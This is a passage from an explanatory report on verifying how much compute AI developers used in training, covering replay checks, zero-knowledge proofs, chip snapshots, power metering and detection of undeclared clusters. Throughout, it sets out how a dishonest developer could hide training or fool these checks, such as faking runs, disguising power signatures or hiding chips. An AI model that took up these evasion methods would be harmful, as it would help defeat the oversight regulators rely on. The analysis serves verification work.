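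### Skipped data as cover for hidden data

Skipping declared data can also hide undeclared training. Suppose a developer declares 15 billion tokens for a segment, but skips 6 billion of them and trains on 6 billion undeclared tokens instead. This removes the unusually large weight change that would otherwise reveal the added data.

The verifier can't test the hidden texts directly, but it can test the declared texts they replaced. With the percentages used earlier, λ would rise from 0.10 to 0.46, and retraining the segment on the declared data would produce different weights. To keep λ below 0.15, the developer could replace only about 5 per cent of each segment, though over 15 trillion tokens that would still allow 750 billion hidden ones.

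An equal swap leaves the compute figure correct, but a developer can also use a false claim about one model to hide the training of another. Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model declares 15 trillion tokens but uses only 8 trillion. Training on the other 7 trillion would have taken about 2.9e24 FLOP. The developer could use that compute for an undeclared model, and its total chip hours would still match its declarations. A verifier could rule this out by confirming, with a low λ, that the declared model was trained on all 15 trillion tokens.

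Liu and Sharma's system detected swapped and removed data about as reliably as added data. But it needs a fingerprint of every step, whereas λ needs only the checkpoints and the data.

### Faking the end of a run

*SciCheck* examines a cruder fraud, in which someone trains for part of a run and makes up the rest. It is a system for scientists who want colleagues to verify their training. The trainer posts the planned data, model design and settings to a shared ledger. A second scientist then follows the same plan to train a reference model, using 30 per cent of the data but the same number of steps.

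The second scientist checks the submitted run with a statistical program that compares 15 or 16 measurements from each step, such as the size of the gradient and the change in loss, with those from the reference run. The scientist also retrains 10 randomly chosen segments of 50 steps each. The error allowed in each segment is normally ten times the largest error found when repeating segments of the reference run.

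In the simulated frauds, the trainer stopped after 90, 70 or 50 per cent of the steps. To fake the rest, it copied the measurements from its last genuine pass through the data, added a little noise, and submitted its last genuine checkpoint for every skipped step. The table compares the results for three kinds of model with the prediction from the formula for random checks.

| Share of the run invented | False runs accepted | Predicted maximum |
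|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31–47% | 35% |
| 30% | 2–4% | 3% |
| 50% | 0% | 0.1% |

Detection depended entirely on retraining. None of the statistical methods could distinguish invented runs from honestly reported ones much better than chance, because the copied measurements were genuine. Catching 95 per cent of the runs in which a tenth of the training was invented would require retraining 29 segments instead of 10.

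The system rejected 4.4 per cent of honest runs for an image classifier, whose training doesn't repeat exactly on the chips used, and none for the other two kinds of model. It also accepted one false segment for the image classifier because the tolerance for that model was loose. The trainer had completed only 35 of the 50 steps, but the resulting error of 0.58 was under the limit of 0.65.

The invented checkpoints in these frauds were identical, so a verifier with the whole record would have seen, without any retraining, that the weights had stopped changing. *SciCheck* didn't test checkpoints forged to survive a replay. It also doesn't require the segments to join up or to end in the submitted model, so a trainer could submit genuine segments from one run and the finished weights from another.

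Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing time as repeating the run, mostly because of the reference model. The spot-checks took less than 1.5 seconds, but the models tested had only 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model is at least 140,000 times larger, and a regulator couldn't afford a reference run for it.

Nobody appears to have tried any of these tests for skipped training on a frontier model. The largest model for which Choi and colleagues measured λ had 1 billion parameters. The results were better for that model than for the smallest one, which is a reason to expect λ to work on larger models. But a verifier would first need to retrain a few segments at the larger size to measure the value λ takes when the reported training did happen.

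## Can the figure be proved without revealing data or weights?

To check a training record, a verifier needs the developer's data, code and checkpoints, which are its most valuable secrets. The last checkpoint is the product, so anyone who copied it could keep running the model. A company might take that risk with its own country's regulator but would be far less willing to do so with a foreign one. A government is unlikely to give a rival the weights of a model it considers militarily important. Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier sees everything and keeps it secret, and leave confidentiality to later research.

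### Hashes and a cluster that both sides trust

Choi and colleagues, building on Shavit's proposal, suggest a practical way around this. The developer gives the verifier only hashes of its data and checkpoints. Once the verifier has chosen what to check, the developer loads the full files onto a cluster with no outside network connection. The cluster hashes the files, compares the hashes with the verifier's, runs the checks and reports whether the record passed.

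Some checks need only the hashes of the data points. For example, the certified seed depends on these hashes, so the verifier can recalculate it without reading any of the data. If each data point is a text of 8,000 tokens, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens has about 1.9 billion hashes, which take up only 60 gigabytes at 32 bytes each.

The developer can shorten this list to a single hash with a Merkle tree. It hashes the data points in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, is left. To show later that a particular text belongs to the dataset, it gives the verifier that text and about 31 hashes, which are enough to recalculate the root without revealing the other texts.

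Moving the files is manageable. Retraining five segments of the 70-billion-parameter model's record requires at most ten checkpoints, or 8.4 terabytes, which fit on a few disks. Measuring how far the weights moved in all 1,000 segments requires about 280 terabytes.

The developer has to believe that nothing leaves the cluster except the agreed result, since a hidden transmitter or an uncleared disk could leak the model. The verifier has to believe that the cluster runs the agreed program and that nobody has altered the result. Both need to inspect the program, because a program that reported detailed measurements could leak information through them. Two rival governments would also have to agree on whose chips to use. Choi and colleagues did not build or test such a cluster.

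### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a chip that can hide a program and its data from the rest of the machine. It can also issue a certificate that a particular program produced a particular output (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*). The developer could run the checks in its own data centre and send the verifier only the result and the certificate.

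This removes the need for a shared cluster, but both sides have to trust the company that made the chip. If that company, or a government with power over it, could extract the signing key, it could forge certificates. The certificate also covers only the program that ran inside the protected area, so it doesn't show what the developer's other chips were doing.

### Zero-knowledge proofs from the ground up

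A zero-knowledge proof replaces the trusted machine with mathematics. It lets a developer convince a verifier that a statement about secret information is true without revealing the information. For training, the procedure is:

1. The developer commits to its data and starting weights. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, since it hides the contents and the developer can't change them later.
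2. For each training step, the developer proves that the declared procedure turns the old weights and the next batch of data into the new weights.
3. The developer commits to the final weights, and the verifier checks that the model on sale matches this commitment.

*ZKBoost* (2026), which applies the idea to models built from decision trees, sets out three requirements. An honest developer must be able to produce a valid proof. A developer that can produce a valid proof must have a dataset from which the training procedure yields the model. The proof must reveal nothing about the data or the model beyond the commitments.

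It may seem impossible to check a calculation without repeating it, but there are shortcuts. Most of the work in training consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the developer claims that A × B = C. The verifier picks a random column of numbers, r, and checks whether

A × (B × r) = C × r

If C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the check takes 300 million multiplications, compared with a trillion for the full product. Zero-knowledge systems use related shortcuts on committed numbers, so the verifier learns that the equation holds without seeing the matrices.

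The developer still has to construct the proof, which takes far more computing than the original calculation. The shortcuts also require exact arithmetic, but AI chips round after almost every operation, so the two sides of the equation can differ slightly even when the chip worked correctly. Most systems therefore convert the model to whole numbers first, which means they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed.

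### Why the starting weights matter

Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model trains on 16 million tokens per step. Each step takes 6 × 70 billion × 16 million, or about 6.7e18 FLOP. A proof that exactly 937,500 steps led from certified random weights to the final model would put the training compute at 6.3e24 FLOP. This figure would include all training of those weights, because they started out random and the proof covers every later change to them.

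Without proof of where the weights came from, proving the same 937,500 steps establishes much less. The developer could secretly train on 8.8 trillion tokens, commit to the result as its "starting weights", and then prove the next 15 trillion. Every statement in the proof would be correct, but the true total would be about 1e25 FLOP. In the extreme case, which Choi and colleagues mention for ordinary training records, the developer declares that the weights started at their final values and so has no training left to prove.

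Even a proof with certified starting weights wouldn't cover a secret teacher model. If the rules count the teacher's compute, the verifier would need a separate proof for it.

### What researchers have proved so far

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes proofs of training as feasible for "useful, albeit limited, models". Most early research covered simple methods such as logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no answer from a weighted sum. Garg and colleagues (2023) built an early practical system for proving this kind of training. Kaizen and ZkAudit, both from 2024, extended these proofs to neural networks that recognise images. Confidential-DPproof, from the same year, proves that training followed a particular method for protecting personal data.

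*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collected the performance figures for these four systems. The table also includes VeriLoRA, a 2026 system described in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026). The systems ran on different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| System | Model | Parameters | Time to produce the proof |
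|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression | About 1,000 | 10 minutes, plus an hour for the commitments |
| Confidential-DPproof | Logistic regression | 41,000 | 100 hours |
| ZkAudit | MobileNet v2 (images) | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes per step |
| Kaizen | VGG-11 (images) | 10.1 million | 15 minutes per step |
| VeriLoRA | OPT-13B (language), LoRA fine-tuning only | 13 billion | About 4 minutes per step |

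*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) combined the proofs for different layers and training steps. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the method can handle models with up to tens of millions of parameters.

Kaizen's proof is under 2 megabytes and takes 0.13 seconds to verify, but producing it is slow. At 15 minutes per step, proving 100,000 training steps would take 2.8 years on the same machine, for a network about 7,000 times smaller than the 70-billion-parameter model. More machines could prove steps in parallel, but the total work would be the same. VeriLoRA's model is much larger than Kaizen's, but LoRA trains only a small set of added weights.

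Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a frontier training run would add about 500,000 times the compute used for the training itself. For a run of 6.3e24 FLOP, that is about 3e30 FLOP.

To avoid this overhead, Liang and colleagues instead have the developer commit to a finished model, then prove its loss on texts the auditor chooses after the commitment. They estimate that proving the loss on a 512-token text would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These estimates are sums of separate measurements of the main operations, not timings of complete proofs.

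Proving a model's loss can't confirm a compute figure, because the loss is very weak evidence of how many tokens the model was trained on. Such proofs might still help with the memorization test, which only compares losses. At 131 seconds per proof, one chip would need about three days to prove the losses of 1,000 texts at two checkpoints. The developer would have to reveal those texts but not the weights. Nobody appears to have tried this.

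### A blueprint for frontier pre-training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that the enormous overhead comes from how earlier systems work, not from zero-knowledge proofs themselves. Their design is in effect a private version of the retraining spot-check. It proves only a random sample of the calculations and checks the rounded arithmetic the chips actually performed.

Before training, the developer publishes a hash that combines the dataset, the starting weights and a secret description of one training step. During training, its software hashes six tables of intermediate results in every layer at every step, and links these hashes in a chain. The auditor's devices hash the traffic on the cables between servers. Without that outside evidence, the developer could invent a consistent chain for training that never happened.

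The auditor fixes its random choices in advance but reveals them only when the chain is complete. The developer then reruns the chosen parts and proves that the sampled numbers are correct. If 1 per cent of the numbers in a table are wrong, the chance that a sample of 4,605 misses them all is about 1 in 10^20. Sampling makes the proof of a step roughly 100,000 times smaller than a proof of every operation.

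A full step of Llama 3.1 405B would still take about seven hours to prove on 1,024 chips. The auditor would therefore ask for proofs of about ten full steps, plus thousands of smaller proofs. This would cost an estimated $326,000 for a $100 million training run.

A compute threshold needs fewer proofs. Every step requires the servers to exchange data, so the auditor's devices can count the steps and compare the total with the chain. A model with larger layers than declared wouldn't fit the committed weights. If the developer used k times the declared data, a share 1 − 1/k of the inputs would be missing from the committed dataset, and Q random checks would find at least one with probability

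1 − k^(−Q)

With ten checks, this is 99 per cent when k is 1.6 and 84 per cent when k is 1.2. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking compute alone would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

### How much of the blueprint exists

The title says that such verification "is possible", but this is an argument supported by a few measurements. Nobody has built the complete system.

| Part | Estimated cost, as a share of training | Evidence |
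|---|---|---|
| Making training exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with 8 chips |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for software that still needs optimising |
| Producing the proofs | 0.33% | Estimate |

The total overhead is about 2 to 10 per cent, so the upper end barely fits the claim of a "single-digit-percent" overhead. The overhead from repeatability rises with the length of the training texts, from 1.6 per cent at about 2,000 tokens to 8.2 per cent at about 8,000. Large runs often also split each layer across several chips, which could add another 6 to 10 per cent with existing software. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the real effect to be small but haven't measured it.

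They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, until mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for specially designed verification chips. Thirteen open problems remain, of which they single out three: faster repeatable software for attention, a reliable way to match network traffic to the model's calculations, and a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass at a useful scale. They consider the proof the riskiest, because failure would mean redesigning the whole method. Kaizen has already proved backward passes for a 10-million-parameter image network, but with converted numbers. Doing this for a language model with the chips' own rounding remains unsolved.

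The basic version of the design also doesn't prove that the starting weights were random. The developer commits to them and proves only that the first step used them. A developer could train secretly on another cluster, without the auditor's devices, and commit to the resulting weights as the starting point. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list proof of the weights' origin as a future upgrade. A certified seed looks like a natural solution, since random weights reveal nothing secret except the model's dimensions. A developer willing to reveal those could let the verifier generate the weights and compare their hash with the committed one.

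Storage is another difficulty. The budget allows for the weights from the last 100 steps, which take up 81 terabytes for Llama 3.1 405B. Keeping the weights from all of a run's 100,000 steps would take 81,000 terabytes. The alternatives are to replay training from saved checkpoints or to finish checking each stretch of the run before deleting its weights.

Chips also make silent errors, perhaps 100 to 1,000 in a run of this size. If each affected a different step, a random sample of 1,000 steps would include 1 to 10 of these errors. An honest developer could fail the checks on those steps, and a dishonest one could blame a falsified step on the hardware.

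The blueprint covers only pre-training at a single site, and only for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It would suit Llama 3.1 405B but not DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model that selects which weights to use as it runs. To cover such a model, the developer would also have to commit to each of those selections. For reinforcement learning, the developer would have to prove that the model generated the answers it was then trained on. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics and programming tasks, where a fixed rule can mark the answers instead of a second model.

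## Can chips and power readings show how much computing was done?

A training record, or a cryptographic proof based on one, covers only a model that the developer has declared. If the developer trained a second model in secret, the verifier has no record of it to replay. But that training still ran on chips and used electricity. A verifier with access to the chips could estimate how much computing they did and check whether the developer's declarations account for all of it.

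*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides this task into two parts. The verifier has to account for all the work done in data centres it knows about, and it has to rule out hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips. Cloud bills can help with the first part, but they show only how long a customer had the chips.

### Snapshots of the weights

Shavit proposes using the chips' own memory as evidence. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip in a training run holds a piece of the weights, often millions or billions of numbers, and updates it at every training step. The proposed procedure is:

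1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip and copies its piece of the weights to the developer's storage.
2. The firmware hashes the copy. It keeps the hash in memory that no other program can change, or signs it and sends it to a server the verifier trusts.
3. The developer reports every hash, along with hashes of the training record that explains it.
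4. The verifier chooses chips at random and inspects them. Inspectors check the serial number, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
5. The developer loads the matching records onto a cluster that both sides trust, which replays parts of them and checks that they lead to the logged weights.

The snapshots have to be taken at random times because a developer that knew when the next one was due could swap in false weights just beforehand. A different training run would be extremely unlikely to produce the logged weights, so the developer can't use another model's training record to explain a snapshot from a secret run.

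Inspectors have to see the chips in person because a developer with unlimited access to a chip could probably defeat its security features, but most such attacks visibly damage the chip. Developers who don't want foreign inspectors in their data centres could remove the storage from the selected servers and send the servers to a neutral site.

### How many chips to inspect

The verifier doesn't have to inspect every chip, because one incriminating snapshot is enough. Suppose a law sets a limit of H FLOP and, as described earlier, the verifier wants to catch runs of at least 2H. If each chip performs a operations per day, the second half of a run needs at least H ÷ (a × T) chips to finish in T days. If the developer owns M chips, the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part is

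u = H ÷ (a × T × M)

The chip must also have logged a snapshot during that time. With an average of r snapshots per day at random moments, the chance of at least one in T days is 1 − e^(−rT). The chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence is therefore

w = u × (1 − e^(−rT))

As with random checks of segments, the chance that s inspections all miss the evidence is (1 − w)^s. To catch the run with probability p, the verifier needs

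s = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − w)

For example, the limit might be 9.9e24 FLOP, just under the European threshold. Shavit assumes that an H100 chip performs 1e15 operations per second, or 8.64e19 a day, so the second half of the run would occupy about 3,800 chips for 30 days. If the developer owns 100,000 chips, u is 3.8 per cent. If each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, 95 per cent of the chips involved would log at least one in that time, so w is 3.6 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching the run, the verifier would need to inspect about 62 chips every 30 days, or roughly 760 a year.

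Shavit's own figure is 771, apparently because the published table uses a slightly simpler approximation. The rows below come from that table, and the last two models are projections.

| Compute limit | Model of that size | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1e23 FLOP | GPT-3 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 2.6e24 FLOP | PaLM | 2,980 | 299,000 |
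| 9.9e24 FLOP | 280 billion parameters | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3e26 FLOP | 1 trillion parameters | 60 | 6,020 |

A limit ten times higher requires about a tenth as many inspections, because a larger run uses more of the chips. The approximation overstates the number of inspections needed when a run uses much of the stockpile. For the trillion-parameter model and 100,000 chips, the full formula gives about 45 inspections a year, compared with 60 from the approximation.

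The figures are for a developer that uses its chips at full speed. At 40 per cent of full speed, the run would need 2.5 times as many chips, and the verifier could catch it with about 300 inspections a year instead of 760.

A developer can't gain much by training on fewer chips for longer, because the verifier would carry out more rounds of inspection in that time. Shavit calculates that stretching a run out this way lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 per cent, even if the run takes 100 times as long. Using more chips for a shorter time doesn't help either, because the same number of snapshots would be spread over more chips.

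Several companies could each contribute a few chips to the same run, so Shavit suggests sampling the world's chips as a single stockpile. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of 2e25 FLOP within 30 days would take about 232,000 inspections a year, or 232 inspectors doing 1,000 each. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had about 280 inspectors in 2021.

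### Using snapshots to test a declared run

Snapshots can also expose a smaller misreport in a declared run, because the developer has to explain every snapshot, including those below the limit. For example, the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model with a k of 1.6 declares 15 trillion tokens but trains on 24 trillion. At 40 per cent utilisation, the run would occupy about 4,900 H100 chips for 60 days, and each chip would log about six snapshots.

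If the undeclared 9 trillion tokens came last, they took up 37.5 per cent of the run. On average, about 2.25 of each chip's snapshots would then show weights that the declared record never reaches. The chance that a chip has at least one such snapshot is 1 − e^(−2.25), or 89 per cent, so inspecting two chips would probably be enough. If the developer mixed the hidden data in throughout the run, the verifier would have to rely on the retraining check to find a mismatch between the record and the snapshots.

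This example assumes that the logging works, and Shavit presents the scheme as a high-level design with several unsolved problems. The firmware has to locate the weights in memory, and their location varies between training programs. The same chips also run climate models and other software that has no weights to log. Shavit expects that some chips will have to be exempt until firmware can distinguish these uses, and a dishonest developer could train on the exempt chips.

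Many older chips lack the necessary security features. Developers would also have to keep records of even their smallest runs, because a verifier can't tell from one piece of the weights whether a run was large or small. The final check replays a training record, so it has the same weaknesses as any other such replay.

### Subtracting the declared work

Compute accounting avoids changing the chips. In the version that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes, sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, provide an estimate of the total work. A separate cluster that both sides trust re-runs parts of the declared work to check that the developer described it correctly. The verifier then calculates

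unexplained computing = total computing − confirmed declared work

The partial replay that Scher and Thiergart propose for agreements between states could supply the second figure. A large remainder would mean that the chips did something the developer hadn't declared, even if the verifier didn't know what it was.

Recomputation makes the remainder hard to interpret. Suppose 5,000 H100 chips run for 60 days, and the verifier somehow knows that they performed exactly 8.4e24 operations. The developer declares one run, in which it trained the 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. Two different histories fit the total:

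| | Honest developer | Dishonest developer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | 15 trillion | 20 trillion |
| Operations per token | 8N, because it repeats the forward pass | 6N |
| Total operations | 8.4e24 | 8.4e24 |
| k | 1 | 1.33 |

Recomputation repeats the forward pass to save memory and doesn't change the resulting weights, so replaying a segment of the declared run wouldn't show whether the developer used it. A developer could declare a program with recomputation, run a faster one without it, and use the time saved for hidden training.

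If the verifier refused to count repeated work and subtracted only the 6.3e24 operations that the training required, the honest developer would be left with 2.1e24 unexplained operations, a quarter of the total. Requiring developers to use efficient programs would reduce the problem, but the verifier would have to know how efficient a program can be on a particular cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists this as an open research problem, along with predicting how much power a given workload should draw.

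### Checking the answers given to users

Companies also use their chips for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. A developer could exaggerate this work to hide training. Suppose it has 5,000 H100 chips and says they spend 60 per cent of their time on inference. If it invented a third of the answers in its logs, it would free the equivalent of 1,000 chips for training. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips could perform about 1.2e25 FLOP in a year, above the European threshold.

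To check this, the developer could regularly give the verifier a hash of its log of prompts and answers. The verifier would choose some entries at random, and the trusted cluster would run the declared model on the same prompts with the same random numbers. If inference were exactly repeatable, every genuine answer would match token for token. If a third of the answers were invented, ten checks would have a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one.

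Ordinary inference isn't exactly repeatable. The software processes several users' prompts together, and the grouping can change how the chip rounds its results, and therefore the answer. If the verifier has to tolerate such differences, a developer could use a smaller model than it declared, or the same model with less precise numbers, and blame the mismatches on rounding. If 8-bit numbers let the model answer twice as fast as the declared 16-bit version, the developer could use half of the declared inference time for training.

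Reproducing the declared answers exactly would close most of this gap. The developer couldn't invent answers, and a model that uses less compute would have to give exactly the same ones. The verifier could then calculate how much computing the declared answers required and subtract it from the total, which would leave little room for hidden training on a busy cluster.

A developer could still hide some training. It could use chips that would otherwise be idle when few people are using the service, or computing capacity saved by reusing stored results when many prompts begin with the same text. Reinforcement learning is a larger problem, because the model's answers can be genuine inference and also material for training. In the earlier example, where a developer trained on one generated token in ten, generating the answers took 77 per cent of the compute. The developer could record that part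 as ordinary service to users, so the verifier would have to check who asked for the answers as well as whether the model produced them.

### Estimating operations from power

Compute accounting also requires a figure for the total computation performed. Multiplying the number of chips by their running time isn't precise enough, because utilisation varies. At 20 to 60 per cent utilisation, 5,000 H100s running for 60 days could perform between 5.1e24 and 1.5e25 FLOP. Power readings could narrow this range, because every operation uses energy.

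A 2026 experiment tested the idea on two Nvidia V100 chips, which are several generations old. A program imitated language-model training in 88 configurations, which varied in model size and shape, text length and other settings. The estimator measured the chips' power draw, their memory activity and the traffic between them, but couldn't see the program's code.

The basic formula subtracted the energy the chips would use when idle and allowances for the other activity from the total energy, then divided the rest by the energy needed per operation. The experiment calibrated these values on two-thirds of the configurations and tested them on the remaining third, repeating this for 200 random splits. Software that counted the operations directly provided the correct answers.

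| Method | Median error |
|---|---|
| Basic formula with all three signals | 15.1% |
| Basic formula with power alone | 12.9% |
| Small neural network with all three signals | 10.4% |

The basic formula worked better with power readings alone, so a verifier might not need to measure memory and traffic, which is harder. An earlier version of the experiment on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small single-board computer, had a median error below 10 per cent.

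Half of the errors are larger than the median of 10.4 per cent. If the errors follow a bell curve, the typical error is about 15 per cent. By the reasoning used earlier, keeping both false alarms and misses to 1 in 100 would then require a k of about 2, rather than the 1.6 that would be enough if the typical error were about 10 per cent. With power alone, it would require a k of about 2.4.

Measuring for longer might not reduce the error much, because the estimator was consistently too high for some configurations and too low for others, and a real training run keeps roughly the same configuration for weeks. The verifier could reduce this error by running the declared program on similar chips and measuring its power use, provided the developer had declared the right program.

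These results came from cooperative tests. Workloads designed to mislead the estimator raised its median error to about 25 per cent, and the worst under-count was 41 per cent. At that under-count, a developer that used 1.6 times the compute it declared (k = 1.6) would appear to have used about 6 per cent less than it declared.

The experiment was also very unlike training in a real data centre. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 8,000 times as many chips, each much faster than a V100. The simulated runs used random tokens, and the test included only configurations that kept both chips busy at least 80 per cent of the time. The chips' own sensors measured the power, and a dishonest operator might be able to falsify their readings. A meter on the building's supply would be easier to protect from tampering, but it would also measure the power used by cooling, storage and every other job in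 the building.

### How much work a power meter can miss

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work would be consistent with an honest power reading. They assume a perfect meter that nobody can falsify, and that the declared work really took place. The meter gives the total energy, which is

energy = declared operations × energy per operation + hidden operations × energy per operation + overhead

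The energy per operation varies, even on the same chip. In measurements on an Nvidia A100, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers the chip was multiplying. Transistors use energy when they switch, and some numbers cause more switching than others. The number format matters even more, with an 8-bit operation using as little as 0.79 picojoules and a 32-bit operation as much as 19.5.

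If a developer's declared work used 1.10 picojoules per operation but could plausibly have used 2.19, the developer could use about half of the energy the verifier would accept for other work. Overhead, such as the power an idle chip draws, varied too, by 41 watts.

Kimpson and colleagues express the hidden work as β, the number of hidden operations divided by the number the chip could perform at peak speed in the declared number format. If the verifier knows only the total energy and the declared format, β could be as high as 1.16. β can exceed 1 because hidden 8-bit operations can run twice as fast as declared 16-bit ones.

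This is an upper limit that assumes everything the verifier can't see favours the developer at once. In an actual test, runs with hidden work used the same energy as runs without it, even when the hidden work took up as much as 41 per cent of the chip's capacity. Declared work took up 21.6 per cent, so the true total was up to 2.9 times the declared one.

More generally, if declared work fills a share h of the chip's capacity, k can be as high as 1 + β ÷ h. The table gives the paper's worst-case β for any level of use, and the k that the paper's formula allows when h is 40 per cent. Each row adds a condition to those in the row above.

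| What the verifier knows or assumes | Worst-case β | Highest k at 40% use |
|---|---|---|
| The total energy and the declared number format | 1.16 | 3.8 |
| The energy the declared work needs, from re-running it at the same clock speed | 0.34 | 1.7 |
| Hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as a tested language-model layer | 0.071 | 1.15 |
| The chip was already running, so its overhead can't have been that of a cold one | 0.059 | 1.12 |

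A power meter alone would therefore fall far short of detecting a k of 1.6, while re-running the declared work would bring the limit close to 1.6. If the verifier could also assume that any hidden training used 16-bit numbers, the first two values of k would fall to 2.5 and 1.5. Kimpson and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for frontier pre-training on the A100, whose 8-bit format handles only whole numbers. The assumption would be riskier for newer chips, since DeepSeek trained its V3 model partly with 8-bit numbers.

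The second row also depends on knowing the chip's clock speed. Changing the clock speed usually changes the voltage, which changes the energy per operation. Without the clock speed, β stays at about 1 even if the verifier re-runs the declared work. Kimpson and colleagues say that no verifier can currently measure the clock speed in a way the developer couldn't falsify, though an antenna beside the chips might eventually make this possible.

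The calculation also assumes that the verifier's hardware uses nearly the same energy per operation as the developer's. Measurements on three other A100s agreed to within 2 to 3 per cent, but β might rise from 0.34 to about 0.54 with chips from a different manufacturer. Nobody has extended the formula to a whole data centre, where the developer can choose how to divide the declared work among thousands of chips.

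### Recognising undeclared work

A verifier may be able to tell that a chip is doing something undeclared without counting the operations. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes two approaches from Scher and Thiergart. One is to train a program on examples of permitted and forbidden work. The other is to record only the permitted work and flag anything that looks different.

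Earlier detectors that learned from examples of training reached 97 to 98 per cent accuracy. But they did much worse against some disguises that weren't in those examples, and one detected only 43 per cent of the disguised training in its hardest test.

Kimpson tested the second approach by clamping a probe around a power cable of an H200, a newer chip than the V100 or A100. The probe measured the current about 200,000 times a second, for 23.4 hours in total, while the chip sat idle, ran inference or trained a small, 168-million-parameter language model. The detector learned only from recordings of declared work, which included idle time, reading prompts and generating answers. It compared each five-second stretch of current with those recordings.

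On the test day, Kimpson hid training sessions of between 5 seconds and 4 minutes within declared inference. The detector caught all 188 sessions that counted towards the result, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but only about half an hour of that was inference and the rest was idle time.

The detector could help with compute accounting even though it gives no FLOP figure. If it reliably caught all undeclared work and its alarm was on for 1 per cent of the time, hidden work couldn't have used more than about 1 per cent of the chip's capacity. Kimpson doesn't draw this inference, which would require much more evidence that the detector misses nothing.

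The main weakness is that the detector depends on recordings of permitted work, which have to be made on the developer's own chip. When Kimpson added 18 stretches of training to the 340 recordings that set the alarm level, the detector no longer detected any hidden training of one kind. It raised no extra alarms on declared work, so the verifier would have had no warning. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings and regularly test the detector with known examples of training. A company serving many models would also need recordings of each kind of work.

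The probe measured one chip. Putting a probe on every chip in a large data centre would be a major project, while a single meter for the building would produce a much less detailed signal. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for a pattern that such a meter could still detect. Chips in a large training run calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. Inference does not produce this regular rhythm.

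In simulations, a meter taking two readings a second could detect at least 96 per cent of training runs that nobody had tried to hide, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. The most effective of eight ways of hiding a run concealed it in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day, at least 87 per cent of runs hidden this way were detected. In small training experiments, hiding a run this way also took 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same loss.

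The method could show that a building declared for inference was also training a model. It would be less useful if the developer had declared a training run there but understated its size, because a training rhythm would be expected. The method also flags other work with a similar rhythm. All the power data came from a mathematical model, so the method still needs testing in a working data centre.

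### Clusters that nobody has declared

These measurements help only if the verifier knows where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements, estimates that a facility with the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts continuously. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips could reach 1e25 FLOP in about 29 days.

An electricity company would notice a load of 10 megawatts, but other industrial sites use as much, and nothing about the supply would show that this one was an AI cluster. The verifier would also need the electricity company's cooperation, and an operator could avoid the grid by generating its own power. Internet traffic is also little help, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building and an operator can disguise the rest or disconnect the cluster from the internet.

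Electricity records are more useful when combined with satellite images. A building that looks like an ordinary warehouse from above may draw far more power than a warehouse would, and satellite images may show a site that is missing from electricity records because it has its own generators.

The alternative is to track the chips from the factory. Shavit proposes an international directory that records the owner of every specialised AI chip. The small number of factories makes tracking more practical, since fewer than two dozen in the world could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. Monitors would count the chips as they left the factory and follow them to the buyer, and whoever last held a missing batch would be responsible for it. Owners would have to report sales and losses, and random inspections would check whether they still had the chips registered to them.

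The directory would not automatically include chips sold before it began. Shavit wrote in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and that governments might be unable to find some of them. If 5,000 of the missing chips were as fast as an H100, they could perform 1e25 FLOP in about two months at 40 per cent utilisation. A verifier could therefore rule out only secret runs too large for the missing chips to complete.
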